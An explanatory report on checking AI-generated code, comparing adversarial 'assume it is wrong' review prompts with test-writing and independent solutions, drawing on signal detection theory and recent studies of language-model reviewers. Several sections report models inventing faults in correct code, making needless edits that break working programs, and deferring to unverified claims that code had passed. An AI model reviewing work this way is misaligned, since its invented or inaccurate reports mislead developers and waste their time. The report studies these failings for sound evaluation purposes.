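# Adversarial Checking and Constructive Generation: Two Ways to Find Errors in AI Output

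## What are the two ways of checking AI output, and where do they come from?

Language models sometimes make errors when they write code, datasets and documents, and a checker has to find those errors before the output is used. The checker is often another language model, or the same one again, because people cannot read as fast as models write. The artifact is the piece of output being checked, such as a function, a change to existing code, one item in a dataset or a whole document.

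Checkers look for errors in two main ways. In an adversarial pass, the checker is told to assume that the artifact is wrong and to show where. In a generation pass, the checker produces new material (tests, an independent solution to the same task, a list of things the artifact should contain), and errors show up as disagreements between this material and the artifact. The alternative to both is neutral review, in which a reviewer is asked whether the artifact is correct, with no hint of the answer.

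In this report, "adversarial" describes a checker's stance towards the work. An adversarial pass does not involve an adversarial attack, which elsewhere in AI research means an input designed to make a model misbehave.

### A refund endpoint with three defects

Suppose a shop asks a model to write a refund endpoint, the part of its web service that receives refund requests from other programs. The specification has two requirements: a refund above $500 needs a manager's approval, and the endpoint must record every refund in the shop's ledger. The model returns this:

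```
def refund(order, amount, manager_ok):
    if amount > 5000 and not manager_ok:
        return "needs approval"
    if order.status != "paid":
        return "already refunded"
    send_money(order.customer, amount)
    order.status = "refunded"
    return "done"
```

The code runs but has three defects. The limit is 5,000 instead of the specified 500, so a $600 refund goes out with no manager involved. This is an error of commission, meaning that something in the artifact is wrong. The code also never writes to the ledger. This is an error of omission, meaning that something is missing from the artifact. The third defect comes from the system around the code. The shop runs the endpoint on two servers, and if a customer clicks twice, the two requests may reach different servers at the same moment. Both servers can then read the status "paid" before either changes it to "refunded", and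 the customer gets the money twice.

A neutral reviewer might well pass this code because it checks for approval, appears to guard against repeat refunds, and is short and tidy.

In an adversarial pass, the checker reads the same lines looking for errors and will probably compare the 5,000 with the 500. The ledger error is harder to find because no line contains it; the checker has to go back to the specification and look for what the code leaves out. The checker finds the double payment only if it thinks of a second server. A directed question, which names a condition to examine ("what happens when two servers run this?"), would lead straight to it. Because the instruction presupposes an error, the checker also has a reason to keep objecting after it has found the real ones. It might complain that a refund could exceed the original price, even though another part of the service already caps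 the amount.

In a generation pass, the checker doesn't need to suspect an error. It writes tests from the specification, such as one that checks that a $500 refund goes through without approval and another that checks that a $501 refund does not. The endpoint pays both, so the second test fails. Another test makes a refund and checks for one ledger entry, but there is none. The checker can also write its own version of the endpoint, send the same requests to both versions, and compare the results. Ordinary tests will not reveal the double payment because they send one request at a time to one machine. A test that sends two simultaneous requests could reveal it, but only if the checker thinks to write one.

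A few measures make these outcomes comparable. Each claimed defect is a finding, whether true or false. Say the adversarial pass reports four: the wrong limit, the missing ledger entry, refunds larger than the purchase, and refunds of negative amounts. The limit and the ledger are real defects. The complaints about large and negative amounts are false alarms, findings that are not real defects, because other code already blocks both. The double payment is a miss, a real defect that the checker did not report. Then

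- recall, the share of real defects that the checker reports, is 2/3;
- precision, the share of findings that are real defects, is 2/4.

A neutral review that reported only the wrong limit would have a recall of 1/3 and a precision of 1. Which review is better depends on how much a $600 loss would hurt the shop and how much the shop pays for an hour of a programmer's time.

All of this arithmetic depends on having an oracle, which course notes from Old Dominion University's *Testing* define as the process, person or program that determines whether a test's output is correct. The specification is the oracle for the limit and the ledger. It doesn't mention paying twice, so the oracle for that has to be an expert, or just someone who knows that shops don't want to pay twice. An independent solution is not an oracle by itself. If two versions of the endpoint give different results for a $600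 refund, at least one of them is wrong, but we need the specification to determine which.

### Refutation in philosophy and psychology

The advice to look for errors rather than signs of success is much older than language models. Karl Popper built an account of science on it in *Logik der Forschung* (1935), published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in 1959. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates his argument with the claim that all swans are white, which one black swan disproves but no number of white swans can prove. Popper (1957), in *Science*, added that confirmations of nearly every theory are easy to find if one looks for them. He recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it in terms of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast,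 made a definite prediction about starlight passing near the sun, which the eclipse observations of 1919 could have refuted. Popper held that confirming evidence should count only when it comes from a serious attempt at refutation that failed. By that standard, a review that finds no errors in the refund code is evidence that the code works only to the extent that the reviewer tried to break it.

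According to an old objection, a failed prediction does not by itself show which belief is wrong. The error may be in the theory, the instrument, or the observer. The same objection applies to software. When a test of the refund endpoint fails, the mistake may be in the test.

Popper described how science should proceed. The psychologist Peter Wason tested whether people behave that way in an experiment with 29 psychology undergraduates, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other triples and hearing whether they fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers going up by two, and proposed triples like 8, 10, 12, which also fitted the actual rule. Six of the 29 gave the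 right rule at their first announcement. Before announcing it, they had tried eight triples on average, with 1.79 that contradicted their stated reasons for every one that agreed. The students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four on average, at a ratio of 0.24. In a later study, Wason asked people who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were mistaken. Most said they would keep producing examples that fitted, according to *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, an obituary by two of his former students (Evans and Johnson-Laird, 2003).

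Psychologists came to call this confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought the label misleading. They argued that people have a habit of positive testing, which means trying cases that they expect to have the property in question. Whether the habit does harm depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Positive tests can never reveal the error in a guess that is narrower than the truth, as in Wason's task, but they are the only tests that can reveal it when the guess is broader.

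The refund endpoint fits this analysis. Suppose a tester believes that the code pays up to $500 without approval, but it actually pays up to $5,000. Refunds of $40 or $300 will go through as expected, and the fault will stay hidden until someone tries a refund that the endpoint should refuse. If the model had written 50 instead of 5,000, a $300 refund would expose the fault at once, but a $600 refund would not.

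Does it help, then, to tell people to try to prove themselves wrong? Less than one would expect. In most experiments up to the early 1980s such instructions did not improve performance, according to *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (1984). The experiments in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses* used a broader rule, that the three numbers must be different. People under instructions to disconfirm did propose more triples at odds with their guesses, yet they did not do significantly better, because they could not get hold of the evidence they needed. (Only a triple with a repeated number breaks that rule.)

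Changing the wording worked much better than exhortation. In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, the experimenters stopped answering "yes" and "no" and instead labeled each triple DAX if it fit Wason's increasing rule and MED if it didn't. Success rose greatly, although people tried to contradict their guesses even less often than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and looked for examples of each, so they tested triples they would otherwise have neglected. This experiment is about as close as the early psychology comes to a generation pass. A tester does much the same thing by writing one list of refunds that should go through and another of refunds that the endpoint should refuse.

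Language models show the same habit. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven models number rules to discover, and the models tended to propose triples that fit their guesses. The researchers then tried two prompts from the human studies. One used the DAX and MED framing, and the other told the model to pick a property of its last triple and construct a triple with the opposite property. Among the six models that reason at length before answering, the average share of rules discovered rose from 42% to 56%. The five that answer directly did not benefit reliably, and their average fell from about 19% to 13% under the DAX and MED framing. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are old by now, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between the two groups.

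*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced numbers with words. A model might see three vertebrates when the hidden rule was "animals". If it guessed "vertebrates", it had to try something that wasn't a vertebrate to learn that the guess was too narrow. Across twelve models, those that used more positive tests, which fit the current guess, succeeded less often (a rank correlation of −0.78). The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games and used positive tests 27% of the time. Models without extended reasoning used positive tests 66% to 82% of the time, and the best of them solved 41% of the games. Bertolazzi and colleagues say that the games favour negative tests by design, so the result does not carry over to every kind of error. It would apply to the 5,000 limit but not to a limit of 50.

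### Testing in order to find errors

Software engineering reached a similar position through practice. In 1979 Glenford Myers published a textbook that famously defined testing as running a program "with the intent of finding errors". The third edition, *The Art of Software Testing* by Myers, Badgett and Sandler (2012), rejects as upside down the common view that testing shows that a program works. It argues on psychological grounds that people steer towards their goals, so a tester who wants to show that a program works will tend to choose inputs that are unlikely to break it. A test therefore succeeds when it finds an error, much as a laboratory test succeeds when it finds a patient's ulcer.

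Myers and colleagues describe testing as destructive, and observe that most people prefer making things to tearing them apart. But much of their practical advice is about making things. Testers need to write down the correct output for each test case in advance, because otherwise they tend to accept plausible wrong results. Test cases should include invalid and unexpected inputs. Even testing every path through a program will not show that a necessary path is missing, and the ledger problem is one case of this. Programmers who misread the specification are likely to repeat the mistake in their own tests.

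For Myers, hostility and test-writing were parts of one job. The tester assumed that the program was faulty and therefore wrote better tests. A language model can do either without the other. It can respond to a hostile prompt by reading code without running it, or write two hundred tests without a hostile prompt. Evidence that testing finds bugs therefore doesn't show that a hostile prompt does.

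### Models as critics

OpenAI took the first step towards model critics with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which trained language models on human examples to write summaries of some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. The paper separated several tasks that are easy to confuse. One was to judge whether a summary had any flaw, which is close to neutral review. Another required the model to write a criticism even when the summary was perfect. A further task was to judge whether a given criticism was valid and helpful, so that a score could be used to filter out bad ones.

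To test whether the criticisms helped, the researchers asked people to find as many faults as they could in a summary. People who saw eight criticisms written by the model found about 50% more faults than those who worked alone. Most of the model's criticisms were about something the summary had left out.

More complaints need not mean better checking, however. On summaries by the model, people working alone found something to criticise in 54% of cases and people with help in 78%, but that increase could come from more careful reading or from a willingness to accept any objection offered. To address this, Saunders and colleagues had some writers deliberately plant a flaw in a summary. People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, against 45% with help. The writers also judged similar shares of the criticisms valid, 73% without help and 71% with it.

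This is good evidence that the model's criticisms helped people notice real flaws. It is little evidence about the effect of hostile instructions, because nobody varied the critic's instructions. These summaries also all had a planted flaw, so we can't tell how many objections the critic would have raised to a sound one. Unfounded objections remained a problem with better critics. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code and found, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, that longer critiques tended to include more real problems but also more invented ones and nitpicks.

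When a checker told to assume that the work is wrong reports more defects, there are two possible explanations. The instruction may increase the checker's sensitivity, so that it detects defects it would otherwise miss, or it may only lower the decision threshold, so that the checker reports defects on weaker evidence. Either change can produce more findings and higher recall on the faulty refund endpoint. To distinguish them, we can run the checker on a corrected endpoint, with the limit at 500, the ledger entry in place and a lock against double payment. Greater sensitivity should add few or no defect reports there, whereas a lower threshold alone will increase them.

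## Does assuming the output is wrong make a reviewer more accurate?

Assuming the output is wrong mostly makes a reviewer object more often. In tests that included correct code, prompting models to be suspicious led them to reject more faulty programs and more correct ones, often by about the same amount. Telling models to reason before giving a verdict has produced better results.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the middle of the twentieth century, measures sensitivity and the decision threshold separately.

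### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose a reviewer either accepts or rejects each artifact. Its hit rate is the share of faulty artifacts it rejects, which is recall measured over whole artifacts. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound artifacts it rejects.

In the theory, a reviewer has some level of suspicion about each artifact and rejects it when the suspicion passes the decision threshold. Some sound artifacts look odder than others and so arouse more suspicion, and the theory assumes that these levels follow a bell curve. The levels for faulty artifacts follow a bell curve of the same width, centered on a higher level of suspicion. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, or d′. If the reviewer can't tell faulty work from sound work at all, the curves coincide and d′ is 0.

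Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, but the two rates are enough to recover d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A neutral reviewer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68.

Now suppose we tell the same reviewer to assume that the work is wrong, and it reaches 93% hits with 42% false alarms. Since z(93%) is 1.48 and z(42%) is −0.20, d′ is again 1.68. Only the threshold has moved, from 0.84 to 0.20 standard deviations above the average sound artifact. If the reviewer had become more sensitive, it could have reached 93% hits with false alarms still at 20%, for a d′ of 2.32.

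Precision depends on a further number, the share of artifacts that are faulty to begin with. For 1,000 artifacts:

| | Neutral reviewer | Hostile reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 42% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| If 100 are faulty: right and wrong rejections | 80 and 180 | 93 and 378 |
| Precision | 31% | 20% |
| If 500 are faulty: right and wrong rejections | 400 and 100 | 465 and 210 |
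| Precision | 80% | 69% |

When one artifact in ten is faulty, the hostile reviewer catches 13 more faulty artifacts but rejects 198 more sound ones, or about 15 false alarms for each extra catch. That ratio falls below two when half the artifacts are faulty.

The calculation has two weaknesses. It assumes bell curves of equal width, which can't be checked from a single pair of rates. It also scores only the reviewer's verdict, not the reasons for it, so a reviewer that rejects the faulty refund endpoint because of a variable name is credited with a hit.

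### The same code under a different framing

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how suspicion affects a reviewer's accuracy. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find security vulnerabilities in C/C++, Java and Python code. They kept the code the same and changed a sentence or two around it. They could measure false alarms only on the C/C++ set, which had 435 vulnerable functions and 435 harmless counterparts.

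The researchers framed the task in two ways, each with a reassuring and an alarming version. The first framing described consequences, telling the model either that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly or that missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach. The second changed the task itself, asking the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations, an instruction close to an adversarial pass. In a separate anchoring condition, they told the model that an earlier check had passed or failed the code.

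Framing changed verdicts the most. Between the reassuring and alarming versions, recall differed by an average of 33.2% of its value under a neutral prompt, compared with 23.5% for anchoring. All eight models flagged more code under the alarming framings. On the C/C++ set, switching from the reassuring to the alarming consequence framing raised recall by an average of 25 percentage points and false alarms by 26. For the task framing, the increases were 20 and 18 points. Precision under the alarming framings stayed between 49% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from flagging functions at random, since half of them were vulnerable.

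Suspicious prompts look less useful when compared with the neutral prompt. Warning of a breach barely changed recall; nearly all of the gap between the warning and the reassuring version arose because the reassuring version lowered recall by 25 points. Asking for violations raised recall above neutral by 16 points on average, but it raised false alarms by about 20. Llama 3.3 was the only model whose recall rose more than its false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from flagging 73% of the vulnerable functions and 63% of the harmless ones to flagging about 92% of both.

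Anchoring had less uniform effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall was 28 points higher, and its false alarm rate 32 points higher, when it was told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when it was told the code had been marked safe. For GPT 5.2, both rates fell by about 10 points. The models that followed the anchor arguably had a sensible reason to look harder, since an earlier check had failed, but Shahriar and colleagues point out that looking harder at harmless code should not turn up more vulnerabilities.

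The task was very hard for these models. Their d′ under the neutral prompt, calculated from the published rates, was between about 0 and 0.55. A reviewer with almost no sensitivity has nearly equal hit and false-alarm rates at any threshold, so the two rates had to move together unless the framing improved the models' ability. The experiment is therefore good evidence that suspicion did not give the models an ability they lacked, but weaker evidence about how it would affect a reviewer that starts with a d′ of 2 or 3.

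The one apparent exception involved vulnerabilities that a reader has to find by following values through the code, such as a possible division by zero. On these flaws, the request for violations raised recall by 11 points over neutral, compared with 4 points on flaws that leave visible marks, such as a write past the end of a buffer. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the visible flaws left less room for improvement, because neutral recall was already 91% on them and 79% on the others. A lower threshold would produce much the same pattern by itself. The shift that lifts recall from 79% to 90% on the bell curve would lift it from 91% to between 96% and 97%. So the hostile wording did catch more of the subtle flaws, but the reviewer need not have understood them any better.

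The threshold can also move up. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested only reassuring framings, on two small models that looked for code smells, which are design weaknesses that make code hard to maintain. One prompt stated that the code had already passed an automatic analysis with no warnings. With that prompt, recall for one smell, a method that relies too heavily on another class, fell to zero in both models. The prompt also included an instruction to answer "none", so some of the drop is obedience. Recall for that smell recovered to 39% and 59% with a prompt that labeled the user's claim as unverified and required the model to collect evidence from the code before judging.

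### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A reviewer can become more suspicious without being told to. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each paired with a correct program and a buggy one. They used three prompts. In the first, the model only had to answer yes or no to whether the code met the requirement. In the second, it also had to give an explanation, and in the third, it had to give an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. None of the prompts included an instruction to assume a fault, although a request for a fix suggests that there is one.

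Jin and Chen count correct code as the positive class, so what they call a false negative is a correct program that the model rejects. In the terms used here that is a false alarm, and their false positive is a miss. These are the rates for three of the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems:

| Model | Prompt | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
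| | With explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| | With explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| | With explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| | With explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict only | 25.6% | 8.5% |
| | With explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| | With explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

On whole programs, GPT-4o with the fullest prompt caught the four buggy programs it had missed, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught three more buggy programs and wrongly rejected 16 more correct ones. Claude's results on MBPP, a larger set of Python tasks, closely match the worked example. False alarms rose from 58.5% to 62.3%, misses fell from 6.6% to 5.4%, and d′ stayed at 1.29. On HumanEval its d′ rose slightly, from 2.6 to 2.9, but that increase depends on three programs. Mistral Small 3.1 became more lenient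 on HumanEval when it had to explain itself, with false alarms falling from 35.9% to 31.1% and misses doubling.

What did the models object to in correct code? Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of wrong rejections, and four kinds of invented fault made up 87.2% of them:

- an error in the logic, usually without an input that would show it (48.2%);
- a requirement that the task never stated (14.1%);
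- a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" for "at most" (13.2%);
- a misreading of the specification (11.7%).

Complaints about style or speed were rare. That matters because a programmer can dismiss a nitpick about naming in a second, but has to check the specification to evaluate a claim that the refund endpoint mishandles a refund of exactly $500.

These results seem to conflict with the common experience that models do better when they reason. This is probably largely because Jin and Chen's prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so the model could use the explanation only to defend a decision it had already made.

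In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested this order directly on 114 small hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each design had a correct and a buggy version, and most of the bugs were real mistakes made by language models. In three models that normally give short answers, accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points when they had to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step before giving a verdict, mainly because false alarms fell. Mahmud then tested the two changes separately. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict, with no other instruction, added 8 points on average. Asking for step-by-step tracing while the verdict still came first tripled the length of the answers but did not improve accuracy.

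Some of that gain could come from a change of threshold, since a reviewer that rejects far too much will score better just by rejecting less. GPT-4.1 improved from 70% to 86%. With its original d′ of about 1.9, the best possible threshold would have raised its score to roughly 83%, so it probably also became somewhat better at telling correct output from incorrect output.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

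A reviewer who assumes the output is wrong can reject a faulty program without finding its actual fault. Shahriar and colleagues observed that models under pressure often flagged vulnerable code but gave a plausible, mistaken explanation. The researchers did not count how often the framing prompts had this effect.

Mahmud audited all 1,309 correct rejections of buggy circuits that models made under an ordinary prompt. Two models judged whether each explanation named the real defect, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked the explanations labeled as false. The real defect was named in 94% of the explanations. The failures were concentrated in models that reject a lot of correct code. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy circuits but correctly explained only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a circuit whose reset was wrong, but they objected to a piece of legal syntax and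 didn't mention the reset.

In Jin and Chen's tests, when GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program under the fullest prompt, its explanation matched the true type of bug in 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The mismatches overstate the share of useless explanations, because the types are broad categories like "missing logic" and "wrong value", and a model can point at the right line but choose the wrong category. In one of their examples, the explanation identified the faulty condition that ended a loop too early and still counted as a mismatch.

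Either way, a hit rate based only on verdicts overstates how many real faults a suspicious reviewer has found. If the added rejections cite faults that don't exist, a programmer who reads them will look in the wrong place and find nothing, and may well deploy the faulty code.

### Jin and Chen's remedies

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier study that used only correct code, tested two prompts meant to reduce false alarms. The first prompt has the model list the obligations in the requirement and then mark each as satisfied or not. The second has it describe what the program should do, separately describe what the code actually does, and compare the descriptions. This second prompt is partly a generation pass, because the model produces new material and looks for disagreement.

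For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the list of obligations cut false alarms from 47.6% to 28.0%, and the comparison cut them to 14.6%. On MBPP, the comparison reduced false alarms slightly, but the list raised them from 36.3% to 51.7%. The study included no buggy code, so we can't tell how many defects these prompts would have missed, and a reviewer that approved everything would have scored perfectly. The baseline also differed between studies. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval programs in this study and 26.2% in the later one.

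In the 2026 study, Jin and Chen used a filter that checks a model's rejections by running code. When a model rejects a program and offers a fix, the filter runs both the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on further tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification. The filter reverses the rejection if both versions pass and behave alike, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice.

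The filter lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarms on HumanEval from 46.0% to 8.7% and raised its misses from 1.9% to 3.1%. Averaged over the five models, false alarms on that set dropped from 54.8% to 16.3%. These figures overstate the method's usefulness, because the filter relies on the same tests that define a correct program in the benchmark. A team with tests that good could run them and skip the reviewer's argument. The use of the proposed fix does carry over to ordinary work, because a complaint is much easier to check when the reviewer has to supply a version of the program that behaves differently.

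### Newer models and a second look

GPT-4o is an old model, and some recent ones make few errors of either kind on small programs. Under Mahmud's standard prompt, which was close to neutral, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the buggy circuits and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 3.9. Eleven of the twelve models missed 3.5% or less, but their false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%, with GPT-5.4 at 29%. On code like this, a reviewer given a hostile instruction has almost no additional bugs to find, and the instruction could greatly reduce its precision.

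Larger changes leave reviewers much more room to improve. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) from open-source Python projects. Each pull request had introduced a known defect, and the best systems found about a third of these defects.

Their results are also the best evidence that suspicion helps. The researchers compared a single review with a procedure in which the model rechecked its own review after being told that it had "likely MISSED important bugs" and should prefer reporting a possible bug to missing a real one. All four models found more of the known defects. Three gained 6 to 13 points, depending on the model and on which of three AI judges scored the comments. GPT-5.2, the strongest in a single review, gained 3 to 6 points, which could be chance. The share of comments that the judges considered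 useful also rose, whereas a lower threshold for reporting bugs should, on its own, have reduced it.

The suspicious wording may have made the models better reviewers, but the experiment changed several things at once. The procedure also gave the model a second look at the code, and its opening prompt was stricter than the single-review prompt, with an instruction to report only bugs the model was certain of. A second look with neutral wording would have been the natural control. The judges were also told to label comments "noise" only if they were really unhelpful, which made "useful" a generous category. Every pull request contained a defect, so the study cannot show how many complaints the second look would have raised about one without defects.

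### Prompts that forbid an empty report

Some developers go further and require the reviewer to find something. The documentation of BMad, a set of workflows for building software with AI, describes an adversarial review that stops if the reviewer reports nothing. The reviewer must then analyze the work again or explain why nothing is wrong. The documentation warns that an AI told to find problems will find them even when they don't exist, and that users should expect nitpicks and misunderstandings too. It recommends one pass for ordinary work and two for critical work, because later passes produce mostly noise.

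There seems to be no controlled comparison of such a rule with a prompt that permits an empty report. In theory, a reviewer that must always complain has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the fact that it complained doesn't help us tell faulty artifacts from sound ones. The review is then useful only for its individual findings, and only if someone can sort the real ones from the rest. BMad's option of explaining an empty report is therefore important, but its advice on measuring success discourages empty reports, because it treats reviews that consistently find no more than one issue as a sign of insufficient effort. A reviewer held to that standard would have to invent a problem with a corrected refund endpoint.

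Invented faults do more harm when a model acts on them. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) had two small models repeatedly try to fix C++ programs from programming competitions, with no memory of earlier rounds. In one version, the model had to either repair the most important bug each round or answer that there was none. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at its most predictable setting, in runs that began with correct code, a round broke 29% of the programs that were correct before it. In runs that began with faulty code, a round repaired about 2% of the faulty programs. Some runs added and removed the same change indefinitely. Rewriting the whole file did less damage, and in runs that began with faulty code, it repaired programs at a slightly higher rate than it broke them.

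In the same study, shifting a model's internal activity had an effect much like moving its decision threshold. Wang-Lin and colleagues compared the activity of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, on programs it confidently classified as buggy and those it confidently classified as clean. They then added the average difference to the model's activity or subtracted it. Subtracting it stopped all edits, so the model broke no correct programs and repaired no faulty ones. Adding it made the model report more issues and attempt somewhat more edits, including edits to lines that were not in the file.

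### When a lower threshold is worth having

A hostile prompt that only lowers the threshold can still be a good choice. The worked example shows what it depends on. If half of the artifacts are faulty, as may be true of first drafts on a hard task, the hostile reviewer costs fewer than two false alarms per extra catch, and few teams would refuse that. If one in ten is faulty and someone needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each extra catch costs about two and a half hours. That is a bargain for code that can pay customers twice and a waste for the colour of a button. (The exact break-even point depends on the cost of a miss relative to the cost of a false alarm.)

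The trade-off between catches and false alarms also worsens as the threshold drops. Suppose the hostile reviewer in the example, with one artifact in ten faulty, becomes even more hostile and reaches 98% hits. At the same d′, its false-alarm rate is about 64%, and each of the last five catches adds about 40 false alarms. Mildly encouraging suspicion may therefore be worthwhile even when ordering the reviewer to find fault no matter what is not.

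Assuming the output is wrong works much better when findings are easy to check. For example, one test request can confirm that the refund endpoint pays $600 without approval, so a reviewer can make many such claims without creating much work. When no test can settle a finding, a refutation stage, in which other agents try to disprove it, can remove some false alarms before they reach a person.

Without such a filter, whoever reads the reports has to weed out the false ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), they closed the scheme permanently after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

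## Which errors does a fault-finding review catch, and which does it miss?

A fault-finding review is best at catching errors that a reader can point to. It catches wrong content more reliably than missing content. It also tends to miss problems that depend on how people will use the output, even when the reviewing model can explain those problems once someone mentions them.

### What a checker needs to know

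Errors can be sorted by what a checker needs in order to see them.

| What the checker needs | Example | In the refund endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | Code that divides by a number that can be zero | None of the three defects |
| The text and the requirement | A 10% discount on orders over $40 that the code applies to each item over $40 instead | The 5,000 limit and the missing ledger entry |
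| The rest of the system | A function that passes a ticket's number from one database to code that expects its number from another | None of the three defects |
| Knowledge of how the output will be used | A scheduled job that runs on two machines and emails every customer twice | The double payment |

The discount and ticket examples come from Columbia DAPLab, a research group that built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and sorted the hundreds of resulting failures into nine patterns. The group found that the tools made more mistakes as the number of files grew.

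Nobody could find the refund endpoint's defects from its text alone, because a reader without the specification has no reason to prefer 500 to 5,000 or to expect a ledger. The third row also matters for false alarms, since only a checker that reads the rest of the service can learn that the service already caps the size of a refund.

An error can move to a different row when the checker gets more material. For example, if the checker can read a configuration file showing that the shop starts two servers, the double payment becomes an error that the rest of the system reveals. The same scheme works for datasets. A checker needs to see the other items to notice a duplicate question, and needs to know the dataset's purpose to notice that a correct question is too easy.

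### The retry wrapper

The most striking evidence about the last row comes from *The Bug That Shipped*, by the pseudonymous developer KatanaLarp (2026). KatanaLarp had five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Codex-5.3, write code for ten situations that often cause failures in live use. All five had extended reasoning turned on, and each reviewed its own code in the same conversation. Over more than 3,700 trials, the models reported about 13% of the critical deployment failures when asked an open question such as "any concerns?" and all of them when asked directed questions.

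One task was a retry wrapper, a function that calls an outside service such as a payment provider and tries again if the call fails. In simplified form, the models wrote this:

```
def call_with_retry(request):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return send(request)
        except ServiceDown:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise
            sleep(2 ** attempt)
```

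The wrapper waits one second after the first failure and two seconds after the second, which gives the service time to recover. This works for a single client. But if the provider goes down and 1,000 clients fail at the same moment, all of them retry together one second later, and again two seconds after that. If the provider has just restarted, the simultaneous requests may crash it again. Programmers call this a thundering herd. The usual fix is to randomize the wait, say to between one and three seconds instead of exactly two, so that the 1,000 requests arrive at about 500 a second.

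(KatanaLarp also claims that the fixed waits pull clients that failed seconds apart into step. That seems wrong, since equal waits leave clients as far apart as they started. The danger is to clients that fail together.)

When the models reviewed the wrapper, they wrote that the logic was sound. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called it at once, they described the thundering herd problem and recommended random waits. Without that question, Codex-5.3 mentioned the problem in 63% of reviews and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4%.

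The models did worse on a program that runs scheduled jobs. They had added a lock, which stops two threads inside one copy of the program from interfering with each other. But if the company runs two copies, the lock doesn't stop each copy from running every job. Four of the five models never mentioned this problem in an open review, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. KatanaLarp concludes that models are less likely to notice a problem the further it is from the code: they catch wrong logic fairly reliably, sometimes notice a production problem with a one-line fix, and almost never notice one whose fix lies outside the program.

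That pattern is plausible, but the evidence for a smooth gradient is thin. On the retry wrapper, the best and worst models differed by 59 points, a spread large enough that the gap between most models' results on the two tasks may not be reliable. A third task doesn't fit the pattern well either. The models were asked to export a database table to a file, and they wrote code that loads every row into memory at once, which would need about 500 GB for a table of 500 million rows. One reviewer misread a line in the code it was given and praised the code for handling the rows one at a time.

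### What a directed question gives away

The 100% figure shows that the models can work out the failure when asked what happens if 1,000 clients call a function at once. But that question reveals that simultaneous calls matter, which is most of the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that an adversarial instruction alone would lead the models to the failure.

KatanaLarp acknowledges that anyone would expect some gap between open and directed questions, but does not report testing a prompt that told the models to assume the code was broken without saying how. The article's opening says the successful question asked what could break in production, which would be closer to such a prompt. But the questions it quotes for the individual tasks name specific conditions: 1,000 clients, two instances behind a load balancer, and 500 million rows.

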